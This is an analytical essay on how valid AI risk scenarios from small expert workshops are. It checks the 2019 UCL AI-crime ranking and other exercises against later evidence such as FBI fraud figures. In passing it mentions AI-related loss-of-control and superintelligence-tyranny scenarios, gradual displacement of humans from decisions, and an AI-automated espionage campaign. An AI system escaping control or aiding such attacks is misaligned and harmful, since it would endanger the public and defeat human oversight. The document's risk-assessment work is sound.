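# How valid are AI risk scenarios produced by small expert workshops?

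## What is an expert scenario workshop, and what would make its results valid?

An expert scenario workshop is a meeting at which invited specialists imagine how events might unfold. Between about 5 and 70 people take part, for anything from a few hours to a few days, and the organisers then write up the results as a list of threats or a set of scenarios. Military planners took up scenario writing in the 1950s, and large companies followed. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now use the method to think about harm from artificial intelligence. Because many of the harms that worry them have never happened, nobody can work out a rate from past cases, and they have to rely on the judgement of people who know the technology.

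The results then appear in security strategies, company safety policies and international reports. A reader who sees "experts identified the following threats" cannot easily tell whether other experts would have identified the same ones, or what the group missed.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists scenario planning under risk identification, the work of finding and describing risks, along with threat modelling, forecasting and risk taxonomies. It puts Delphi panels (experts who answer anonymously over several rounds) and red teaming (testing a system by playing its adversary) under analysis and evaluation, which determine how large a risk is and whether anyone should accept it. By this division, a scenario workshop is a way to identify risks. If it also ranks the threats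 it finds, it is doing analysis and evaluation too, and its success at finding threats is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

### From the guest list to the report

The organisers of an expert scenario workshop first decide which professions are relevant, and then whom to invite from each. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people. In their 2026 account of the day, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the participants as security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of the AI industry.

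Organisers usually next send participants a briefing paper so that the group starts from common ground, and that paper can contain much of the eventual result. Before the Ottawa workshop, participants received a background paper containing the scenarios, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted into the scenario chapter of their report. Participants spent the day discussing what those scenarios would mean and what governments could do about them.

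Participants can generate ideas by talking around a table, writing silently on cards, or contributing remotely. The Ottawa organisers used breakout groups, and facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, ran two of them. In 2023, staff at the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy democracies on policy, instead collected candidate items from their own research and earlier events. They then asked the members of an expert group on AI futures to add to the draft and correct it in their own time.

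Someone then has to consolidate the list, deciding, for example, whether "voice-cloning scams" and "deepfake fraud" are one threat or two. These decisions change the length of the list and sometimes the ranking, because a threat listed as three separate items splits its votes among them. The OECD's staff finished with 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions).

Participants then rate or vote on the items. OECD experts scored every item from 0 to 10 for importance, meaning how much governments should focus on it, and again for "actionability", meaning how far a group of like-minded countries could make a difference. The staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item. To sketch desirable and undesirable futures, the staff took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those that were also in the top half for actionability. A risk that the experts considered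 both grave and nearly impossible to act on would therefore be left out of the raw material for the scenarios, even though the OECD labelled such items "heightened attention needed".

Finally, the organisers write the text. Participants in Ottawa could comment on a draft, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota add the usual warning that the final version does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. From the guest list to the final draft, the organisers therefore make at least as many choices as the experts do.

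### Three different products

People use the word "scenario" for things that have little in common. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeats a common complaint in futures studies that few of the field's techniques have caused as much confusion as scenarios. To distinguish the main meanings, suppose a health ministry asks twelve specialists how AI could harm hospitals over the next three years.

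An expert workshop might produce a threat list, a risk scenario or a future-state scenario. A threat list has entries such as "criminals use cloned voices to obtain drugs". University College London's workshop on AI and crime produced a list of this kind. A risk scenario is a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. For example, a gang records a consultant's voice from an online lecture, clones it, telephones the hospital pharmacy at night, orders opioids for a patient who does not exist and sends a courier. A future-state scenario describes a whole possible world. For example, in 2030 software agents place most hospital orders, night staffing has halved, and no regulator inspects the software. A ministry can test its policies against that world, where the drug theft is one of many things that could go wrong. The UK Government Office for Science wrote future-state scenarios for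 AI in 2030.

The five Ottawa scenarios are future states too. One of them, "Hyperpower", is a world in which a single actor controls a superintelligent AI system, and the particular risk is global tyranny. If no such world exists in 2030, that is not evidence that the risk was imaginary in 2025. A risk scenario makes a narrower claim, and a critic can challenge each step in it.

### Who met, and what became of the results

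A scenario study can consult experts without holding a workshop, as Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti did in *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, a paper for the June 2026 ISCRAM conference on information systems in crisis management. They searched two databases, narrowed 305 records to 18 studies, and wrote three scenarios from what they found. They then interviewed four experts, one at a time, about how likely each scenario was.

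The other case is a company policy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of its policy on catastrophic risk, commits the company to holding workshops with experts, including outsiders "where relevant", to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios. Meta's staff then design tests for what the workshops identify. If the tests suggest that a model would substantially contribute to one of the scenarios, Meta promises to release the model only with safeguards that Meta has checked.

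| Exercise | Who took part | How many | Time | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa workshop, reported by Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Security officials, AI researchers, industry | About 30 | One day, March 2025 | Five future-state scenarios with policy recommendations |
| OECD expert group on AI futures | Members of a standing group with three co-chairs | Names in an annex | Survey from August 2023, then two sessions on one agenda in September | 131 rated items, later the basis for scenarios |
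| Interviews by Helgeland and colleagues | Researchers in AI and related technology | 4 | One interview each | Three cyberattack scenarios, rated High, Medium or Low |
| Threat workshops at Meta | Company staff, sometimes outside experts | Undisclosed | "Periodic" | Threat scenarios that guide the testing of models |

Entries lower in the table disclose less. The OECD and the Ottawa organisers both met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The OECD still attached a list of participants. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe theirs by profession. Helgeland and colleagues give a short, informative profile of each anonymous interviewee. The first, for example, works on AI hardware and claims only a general knowledge of cybersecurity. Meta's description of its workshops gives no panel size, names or dates. The company also withholds the detailed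 steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance openness against security. That concern is fair where weapons are involved, but without this information outsiders can't judge the panel or the scenarios.

Other AI developers describe exercises similar to Meta's. Most of the frameworks published by leading developers include structured threat modelling, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum. But few of these frameworks commit to looking for new kinds of threat. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found most of them close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The companies mostly worked from fixed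 categories such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework suggests.

These documents also have some legal weight. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A threat scenario raised in a workshop can therefore end up in a regulated document within a few steps. A threat that nobody raises there goes untested unless Meta identifies it in another way, such as through literature reviews or reports of serious incidents.

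### What "valid" could mean

Validity is the degree to which a workshop's results support the way they are used. A threat list may be good enough for starting a testing programme but far too weak for dividing a budget. Validity involves at least five separate properties, all of which the hospital case can illustrate.

Take reliability first: the degree to which a second, comparable panel using the same method would produce the same result. The ministry's twelve specialists list eight threats. A second twelve, working in another city, also list eight, and seven of these match. Between them the panels have named nine different threats and agreed on seven, an overlap of 7/9, or about 78%. In symbols, if *A* and *B* are the two lists, the overlap is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. (Somebody still has to decide what counts as a match.)

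Coverage is the share of important threats that a panel names. Suppose investigators conclude three years later that ten AI threats to hospitals were important, and five of them are on the first panel's list. The panel's coverage was then 50%. If *T* is the set of important threats, the first panel's coverage is |*A* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|. Nobody knows *T* on the day of the workshop, and people can dispute it even afterwards, because a threat that the hospitals prevented leaves no victims to count.

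A list can be reliable and still incomplete because the first formula does not include *T*. Two panels can agree on every item and both miss half of the threats that matter, or in principle all of them. The ministry learns more when the panels disagree. If the second panel names a threat that matters and the first does not, the ministry knows that the first panel's coverage was below 100%. Repeating the workshop can therefore expose gaps, but it can never show that there are none.

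Different panels miss the same risks because their members come from the same professions, read the same briefing and remember the same headlines. Some of the OECD's experts raised this concern about their own survey. They said that people lean towards what they already know, and that "AI safety" may have scored strongly partly because people can grasp it. If both hospital panels consisted of security engineers and software vendors, both might overlook the nurses who stop checking the dosing software after a year of correct answers. A third panel with similar members would probably raise the measured reliability and still miss that risk.

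What counts as a gap also depends on the scope the organisers set. Meta's framework is limited to outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, possible only with general-purpose AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company acknowledges that some serious harms unfold gradually and leaves those to other processes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, by contrast, include the gradual displacement of humans from decision-making among their six headline risks. A panel following Meta's criteria would correctly omit this risk, so it would be a mistake to read Meta's list as a general inventory of AI dangers.

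The framework's scope has also changed. In the earlier version, Meta (2025) promised workshops in almost the same words but covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta added loss of control over AI systems when it announced the new version. The company says in the framework that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the first hospital panel gives each of its eight threats a 25% chance, about two should occur. Six would suggest that the panel's figures were much too low. None would prove little, because if the threats are independent, there is a one-in-ten chance of that result even when every 25% is correct. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and most workshops produce none. The OECD's importance scores can't be checked this way because the instructions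 told experts to weigh the size of an impact and its probability together, so a score of 8 could mean either a likely but minor harm or an unlikely catastrophe.

Plausibility is a weaker standard. A scenario is plausible if someone can trace a causal chain from hazard to harm with no impossible link. The cloned voice works only if the pharmacy accepts orders by telephone, so the chain breaks if it accepts only signed electronic orders. Plausible scenarios can still be very improbable. Meta's definition is stricter than the everyday one because it also requires at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate. This makes the framework workable but excludes any real danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate. The 2026 version softens this exclusion by naming some further outcomes for research even though Meta can't yet measure them rigorously.

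Another criterion is usefulness for decisions, which means that the results lead somebody to choose better than they otherwise would have. If the hospital introduces a rule that staff must ring back before they release controlled drugs, the workshop was useful even if no gang ever clones that consultant's voice, because the rule stops a whole class of frauds. An accurate warning can still be useless if the ministry has already acted or has no power to act.

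### Are scenarios exempt from being wrong?

When someone proposes checking scenarios against events, practitioners usually answer that scenarios are not predictions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside what is most likely, accept that some of the futures will look extreme, and ask "What if they occurred?" Helgeland and colleagues similarly describe prediction as extending existing knowledge towards one most likely outcome, and foresight as preparing people for several.

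This defence has some merit. The Ottawa scenarios largely exclude one another, since AI in 2030 cannot both have stalled and have far surpassed human ability, so most of them will not happen. Counting each unrealised scenario as an error would fail every such exercise, including the excellent ones. A good warning may also prevent the thing it warns of. And some researchers think that risk assessors already rely too heavily on likelihood. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) modifies a standard scenario method so that its users look beyond both probability and plausibility.

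A single unrealised scenario doesn't count against the people who wrote it, but the coverage of the whole set can still be tested. Cass-Beggs and da Mota intend their five trajectories for AI capability to "cover the waterfront of the main possibilities", and events by 2030 could show that they don't. They combined the five trajectories with two levels of human control and three patterns of competition among developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures, and then chose five scenarios. They explain why they cut the rest and don't present the result as comprehensive, but several of their reasons rest on predictions that could prove wrong. For example, they dropped the trajectory that ends in roughly human-level AI because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once. If AI instead stays at roughly human level for a decade, none of the five scenarios will describe the situation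 governments have to manage.

An organiser could test reproducibility without waiting for 2030 by giving a second group the same grid of thirty futures and asking which five it would keep. Two groups picking at random would share fewer than one future on average, so an overlap of three or four would suggest that the selection is reproducible. In a harder test, the organiser would withhold the grid and check whether the second group arrived at the same three variables.

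The scenarios' effect on decisions can also be tested. Researchers could randomly assign half a class of officials to receive the scenarios and the other half to receive an ordinary briefing of the same length, then have assessors who do not know which group is which compare the resulting plans. Management researchers have studied this question empirically for years. The Scenario Quality Assessment Method, a 2025 scoring technique, draws on literature that includes studies of whether scenario planning affects performance and how it affects biases and the quality of decisions.

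Helgeland and colleagues state that their scenarios carry no probabilities, but they also publish a table of how probable the four experts considered each one. All four rated AI-assisted ransomware for hire as High. For attacks that combine AI with quantum computers the ratings were High, Medium, Low and Low, and for fully autonomous "cyber armies" they were Low, Medium, Medium and Medium. These categories are rough, because each expert used a different scale and the researchers converted the answers afterwards. Still, the experts agreed completely only about ransomware, which several of them described as an extension of attacks already under way. The researchers attribute some of the spread to professional background, a "lens effect" that they think adds diversity. The spread also makes the results less reliable, since a panel of only the first two experts would have presented the quantum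 threat to policymakers as serious, while a panel of only the last two would have presented it as minor.

The Ottawa report also depends on likelihood, though less obviously. It argues that even a five per cent chance of human-level or superhuman AI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare. That is reasonable, but only if the chance is somewhere near five per cent. If it were one in a million, preparing for such AI would have to compete with preparing for other unlikely disasters, such as asteroid strikes. Scenarios can't be called wrong as long as planners use them to test whether a policy would work in several different futures. Once planners use a scenario to justify spending money on one threat rather than another, they have assumed something about how likely it is, and it is fair to ask what that assumption is based on.

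### Marking the scenarios themselves

Another approach is to grade the scenarios themselves. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) say in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* that little research explains how to tell a good scenario from a poor one. They took criteria from the futures and foresight literature, added creativity as a criterion, and built a method for assessing crisis management scenarios. Before using it on research data, they had scholars and practitioners test it to measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people give the same scenario similar marks.

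Agreement between raters is a sensible first test for any marking scheme, but it doesn't measure the reliability of a workshop. Raters could agree perfectly that a scenario is excellent even if no other panel would have written it. The creativity criterion even works against reliability, because the more original a scenario is, the less likely another group is to come up with it. An organiser who wants imaginative scenarios and reproducible ones may have to run separate exercises.

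Other researchers have scored the quality of scenarios about migration and disease. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*, trained forty Turkish students in a brainstorming technique and asked them what might follow within six months if Turkey closed its border to Syrian refugees. Each student wrote three to six scenarios. More than half of the scenarios were rated high quality for completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency, and students who wrote more scenarios did not write worse ones. Önkal and Dhami, in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, applied the same five criteria to migration scenarios and found that quality differed between best-case, worst-case and baseline versions. If the same holds for AI, scenarios from a workshop that covers only worst cases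 may be less well made than a mixed set.

Professionals' scenarios are not always better than students'. *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) examined the content of 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic and how they were produced. Most of the reported processes tended towards the lower standards, and much of the content was generic. Like a good deal of writing about AI risk, these scenarios were produced in a hurry, about a subject that had suddenly become widely discussed.

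Marks of this kind can reveal a broken causal link or an unexplained assumption, and organisers could collect them with little effort before they publish. But raters can only mark scenarios that somebody has written. A rater could mark down the story of the cloned voice because the pharmacy takes no telephone orders, but couldn't mark the case of the nurses and the dosing software, because neither panel thought of it.

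## How have earlier AI threat workshops fared against events?

Later events can reveal omissions that no rater would find by reading the scenarios, and a few AI threat workshops are now old enough to check this way. The most useful one to check is a two-day meeting on AI and future crime that University College London (UCL) held in February 2019. Its organisers published a ranked list of threats and explained how they calculated the ranking, and police forces and researchers have since collected at least some data on the subject.

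The scoring rules have to come before the results, because a determined reader can fit almost any old warning to some later event. A threat counts as named if its published description, as a reader would have understood it at the time, covers what criminals later did. It counts as ranked correctly if the harm recorded since is consistent with its place on the list. A threat is not yet due if little or nothing has happened and the period the workshop considered has not ended. The UCL delegates looked up to fifteen years ahead, to 2034, and just over half of that time had passed by late 2026.

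This rule reveals omissions sooner than false alarms. A harm that has already occurred but isn't on the list already counts as a miss. Nobody can call a listed threat a false alarm until about 2034, roughly seven years from now, unless it becomes impossible before then.

### How the UCL delegates produced their ranking

Thirty-one people attended, including 14 academics, 10 people from the public sector and 7 from private companies. The public-sector delegates came from police, defence and government bodies, including the National Crime Agency. The companies worked in AI, finance and retail. Most delegates were based in Britain, and three came from Poland. Before the meeting, the organisers collected examples of AI crime from academic papers, news reports and fiction. They opened each of the four main sessions with a briefing that included possible crimes. Delegates then split into mixed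 groups of four to six and could add crimes of their own.

Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on four grids, one for each dimension of the threat. Harm meant damage to victims or society. Criminal profit meant how far the crime would achieve its aim, which might be money, terror or a ruined reputation. Achievability meant how feasible the crime would be. The fourth dimension was confusingly named "defeatability", because a high score meant the crime would be hard to stop.

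Each group placed 16 crimes on a grid with seven columns, which held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes, so only one crime could go at each extreme. This technique, a simplified form of Q-sorting, saves people from deliberating at length over crimes in the middle that they can barely tell apart. It also makes every rating relative, so a group that thought all 16 crimes trivial would have filled the same columns as a group that thought them all catastrophic.

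The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that they considered similar, averaged the scores of the six groups and put the four dimensions on a common scale. They then calculated the overall severity of each threat as

min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit].

The first sum represents how likely a criminal is to succeed, and the second how bad success would be. A crime's severity is the smaller of the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crime scores +1.5 for achievability, +1 for defeatability, −1 for harm and −0.5 for profit. Its severity is min[2.5, −1.5] = −1.5, and it would stay at −1.5 however easy the crime was to commit.

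| Concern | Threats |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disruption of AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots; "snake oil" (fraudulent AI products); data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (shutting someone out of essential online services); tricking face recognition; "market bombing" (manipulating financial markets) |
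| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery of art or music |

That makes twenty threats. Greatrix (2020) also counts twenty in *AI enabled future crime*, a post for the Police Foundation, a British think tank, and University College London's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), gives the same number. The organisers mention only eighteen in their abstract and statistical analysis, and don't explain the difference. They do acknowledge other weaknesses: the crimes varied a good deal in scale, delegates could read the dimensions in different ways, and it was unclear how much weight to give each dimension.

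### Fraud and phishing

The delegates ranked audio and video impersonation first. When the ranking came out, the business technology news site Verdict still described deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) as more of an abstract concern than a feature of actual crime. Criminals have since used them in ways close to the delegates' examples. The delegates imagined someone impersonating a child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, now warns about cloned voices in "family in distress" calls.

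The best official figures come from the FBI's annual report on internet crime complaints, the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which was the first edition with a section on AI. It listed 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, about $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults lost $352 million of that. The AI-related losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all cyber-enabled crime.

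These numbers measure impersonation only roughly. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the scammers used fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as cloned voices and videos. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* shows that about 70% of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, which the delegates' examples did not include. The FBI also warns that its figures may be too low. A victim who doesn't realise that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI in the complaint.

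The workshop named impersonation as a threat, and its high rank fits the record. It is harder to say whether impersonation deserved first place, because most of the other nineteen threats have no comparable figures. Bengio and colleagues consider the criminal use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are.

The delegates were partly wrong about the economics of impersonation. They scored it lower on profit than on the other three dimensions, because they expected criminals to find it easier to take money from individuals than from institutions. But Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe an employee in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's senior executives. One case doesn't disprove the claim that individuals are easier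 targets, but it shows that attacks on institutions can take very large sums.

Tailored phishing, in which AI adapts fraudulent messages to each recipient, also ranked high. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI), describes messages made more believable by references to the victim's online history. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* names phishing as one of four areas where criminal use of AI is accelerating, along with financial crime, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. The delegates also expected criminals to vary their messages automatically to discover what works, and Lawal and Jones report that romance scammers now use language models to test different phrasings. The high rank therefore looks reasonable, although the evidence comes from expert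 descriptions rather than counts of victims.

### Driverless cars, hackers and stalkers

The delegates had recent reasons to worry about vehicle attacks, as attackers had driven into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017. The organisers argued that driverless cars would let one person carry out several such attacks at once. They also expected the cars' safety systems to make an attack harder than with an ordinary car, but the delegates still rated it as highly achievable. No attack of this kind appears in Lawal and Jones's account of AI crime, in Lancaster University's summary, or among the malicious uses of AI in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). If none has happened by 2034, the high rank will look doubtful, but it would be unfair to call it a mistake before then.

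Learning-based cyberattacks ranked only medium. The organisers meant software that learns by trial and error, probes many systems in parallel and then attacks them simultaneously. Delegates thought such attacks would be harmful and profitable but were less certain that anyone could carry them out. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had automated 80–90% of the work, and the Government Office for Science cites this as an example of malicious use. Bengio and colleagues see growing evidence that criminals and groups with links to governments use AI in real attacks. The medium ranking was therefore probably too low, likely because delegates doubted that the attacks were achievable. One possible objection is that an espionage campaign is different from the simultaneous mass attacks that the organisers described.

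Forgery ranked last. The organisers used the term for art or music sold under a false name, and they thought auction houses already had good defences against fake paintings. None of the crime reports above describes AI art forgery as a serious problem, so there is no reason yet to revise the low rank. The FBI's figures do include scams with forged identity documents, but these fall outside the UCL category and don't count against the ranking.

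The low rank of AI-assisted stalking is harder to assess. The organisers stressed that stalking is extremely damaging to its victims, but it scored low for harm because each offence targets one person and, in their view, offers "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". Even a perfect count of stalking cases could not show whether the rank was correct, because it depends on how much weight severe harm to one person should get against slight harm to many. The delegates consistently gave more weight to harm that affects many people. A charity for victims of domestic abuse, given the same grids, might reasonably have put stalking near the top.

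However, the claim about scale can be challenged on the facts. Offenders can now turn innocent photographs of children into convincing explicit images and use them for blackmail, which Lawal and Jones call AI-enabled "sextortion". Each offence has a single victim, but software makes it easy to repeat. UCL's category of large-scale blackmail partly covers this. The organisers mentioned fabricated evidence and a cruder fraud in which criminals falsely claim to have compromising footage, but they did not mention children.

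### Harms with no category

The most serious omission from the UCL list is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. Lawal and Jones report a study that collected 3,512 such images from a single dark-web forum. Assessors found 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real abuse images. Offenders have also trained image models on pictures of real victims. The closest of the twenty categories is evading AI detection, where the organisers mention hiding pornography from automated filters, and they ranked that threat low.

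Intimate images of adults, made without their consent, have no category either. The crime was foreseeable in 2019, because the word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted pornography with celebrities' faces in 2017, and the organisers' briefing listed sexual gratification among the motives for crime. The guest list doesn't fully explain the omission, because the National Crime Agency, which investigates online child abuse, sent delegates. A group may have written the crime on a sticky note, and the organisers may then have merged it into a broader category, such as impersonation. They kept no systematic record of the discussions, so the omission is certain only for the published list.

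The scoring formula would probably have ranked these crimes low even if someone had named them. The delegates scored an offence against one person low on harm, and a low score for harm and profit determines the final severity, however easy the crime is to commit.

Lancaster University's four areas of acceleration give a rough measure of how much UCL's list covers. The list clearly includes phishing and, through impersonation, a large part of AI-enabled financial crime. It leaves out child abuse imagery. Romance scams are debatable, because they combine impersonation and tailored messages but unfold over weeks of conversation. The list therefore covers two of the four areas, or three if romance scams are counted.

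Comparing UCL's categories with the Government Office for Science's list of malicious uses gives a similar result. That list includes fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images. UCL's categories match the first three of these six, or 50%. The weapons are listed as a danger that officials take seriously rather than a harm that has already happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. UCL's remit included terrorism, so the organisers had not excluded the subject.

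### A report whose five years are up

The UCL ranking looks fifteen years ahead, so it is too early for much of the criticism it may eventually deserve. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, so its period ended in February 2023.

The report began as a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The 36 listed participants came mostly from universities, research institutes and AI companies. They heard talks on neglected risks in cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed scenarios and defences in breakout groups. A smaller group met the next day and voted on which preventive measures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and other authors did further research before publishing the report a year later, with 26 names on the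 cover. Because of this later work, the report is not a clean test of what a workshop can produce by itself.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes 19 kinds of attack in its scenario chapter, and the first is the most impressive in retrospect. The paper suggested that AI would write personalised fraudulent messages, that chatbots would win people's trust in longer conversations, and that software might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In an accompanying story, a woman who manages security robots opens a brochure for model trains, unaware that an AI system has studied her online profile and picked trains as the bait. The Hong Kong fraud closely fits the prediction about video calls. It became public in early 2024, about a year after the paper's five-year forecast period ended.

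Whether that counts as late depends on the wording. "Eventually" has no deadline, and the authors said that some of their scenarios might not be technically possible within five years. University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* refers to malicious use "in the coming decade", which would make the same prediction early. A scorer should use the authors' own horizon, because the publicity doesn't change what they predicted. By that standard, the authors named the video call scenario but it happened late, as did the 2025 espionage campaign, which otherwise matches their warnings about automated hacking.

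In one scenario of a physical attack, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb approaches a German finance minister and explodes. Brundage and colleagues offered the story as an illustration, so it shouldn't be marked wrong because no minister has died this way. The general claim behind it, that terrorists would turn commercial robots and autonomous vehicles into weapons, has much less support in crime reports than the claims about fraud do. Drone swarms are harder to score. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely enough to include an army attacking another country, and the Government Office for Science notes that AI has increased the autonomy of weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine. A scorer who accepts military use could count this as at least partial confirmation, but one who expects terrorists would not.

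The report also leaves out sexual imagery. None of its 19 attacks involves it, even though one concerns fabricated video of political leaders and the report discusses synthetic faces and voices at length. The report includes a warning that the list is not exhaustive and that people will invent malicious uses nobody has foreseen. This disclaimer is honest, but it doesn't help readers identify what is missing. The report deliberately excludes mass unemployment and unsafe competition between AI developers, while calling these threats real and urgent, so neither omission should count against it.

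### How the UK government revised its scenarios

Future-state scenarios need a different kind of check, because the people who write them expect most of them not to happen. The Government Office for Science has made one possible by publishing a table that compares its 2026 scenarios with those it developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. Both sets describe the world in 2030 and rate each future from 1 to 5 on several critical uncertainties.

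| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1 to 2; adoption down from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | A new future takes its place; its themes move to Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1; global cooperation down from 2 to 1 |

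One of these changes was clearly a response to events. The office now considers it unlikely that AI will "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. It cites estimates by the evaluation group METR of how long a software task can be before leading models fail about half the time, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million to 800 million between mid-2024 and late 2025. Even in the least dramatic of the 2026 scenarios, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and companies find new ways to build existing systems into products.

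Most of the other revisions have little to do with events. The office raised adoption in the workforce scenario from 3 to 5 because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it, which was just as true in 2023. It lowered safety in the last scenario from 4 to 1 to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately and to absorb those of an overlapping future. Both changes correct the original reasoning, so treating every change in the table as evidence of how quickly AI had moved would overstate how much events had surprised the first panel and understate how much the first draft needed editing.

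The scores are also difficult to compare across the two sets, because the office updated the ends of its scales. The adoption score in Slow Burn fell from 2 to 1 while people and companies were taking up AI very quickly. The new 1 is the lowest adoption the office considers plausible by 2030, which may well be higher in absolute terms than the old 2.

The uncertainties the first panel chose lasted better than its scenarios. After a review, the office broadly kept all five uncertainties from 2023, renamed several, and separated job losses from adoption to make a sixth. This is some evidence that the panel picked useful variables, although the office was reviewing its own work. The replacement of the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" reflects less well on the panel. Two of the five original scenarios had covered similar ground, while none closely matched Augmented Growth, in which AI becomes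 highly capable, most people keep working and developers make real progress on safety.

### Hindsight, vague wording and successful warnings

All of these comparisons have a bias in favour of the workshops. Someone who knows about the Hong Kong fraud will read "impersonation" and think of it at once, while passing over burglar robots and market bombing. A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on such matches. Suppose that a scorer decides that four of UCL's twenty threats have become serious: impersonation, tailored phishing, blackmail and cyberattacks. Three of the four were among the six that ranked high. If the organisers had drawn their six at random, they would have done at least that well about 6% of the time:

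[C(6,3) × C(14,1) + C(6,4)] / C(20,4) = 295/4,845 ≈ 6%.

That looks like moderate evidence of skill, but it depends on one debatable match. A stricter scorer could exclude today's sextortion because it is not the blackmail that the organisers described. Two of the remaining three threats ranked high, and a random draw would do at least that well about 20% of the time. The scorer also chose the serious threats in hindsight, so even the 6% figure makes the ranking look better than it should.

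A fairer procedure would use two groups of raters. One would list the important AI crimes of the period without seeing any workshop's results. The other would match those crimes to the original descriptions, with the ranks removed and some invented threats mixed in to test how readily the raters match crimes to any description. The comparison also needs a baseline of threats already described in published work. The UCL organisers cited the 2018 report in their own review, and that report already described cloned voices and personalised phishing, so part of the 2019 list could have been compiled without a workshop. The organisers don't say which of the twenty threats came from their review and which the delegates added, so readers can't tell how much the meeting itself contributed.

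Vague wording creates similar trouble before scoring starts. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Unlike most of the claims in their scenarios, this prediction had a deadline. It was still almost impossible to check because, as they point out, investigators who find a phishing campaign often can't tell whether AI, ordinary automation or a person wrote the messages. A usable prediction has to specify what evidence would count as well as when it should appear.

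The hardest problem is that people may act on a good warning and prevent what it predicted. Brundage and colleagues made their predictions conditional on defenders failing to build adequate defences. Attacks would therefore confirm the warning, but if none came, its supporters could say that the defences worked. The Government Office for Science's scenarios similarly assume that the UK government does nothing new. Recorded losses also leave out those that were prevented. HSToday reports that one FBI initiative has notified more than 8,000 victims of scams and reduced losses by over $500 million.

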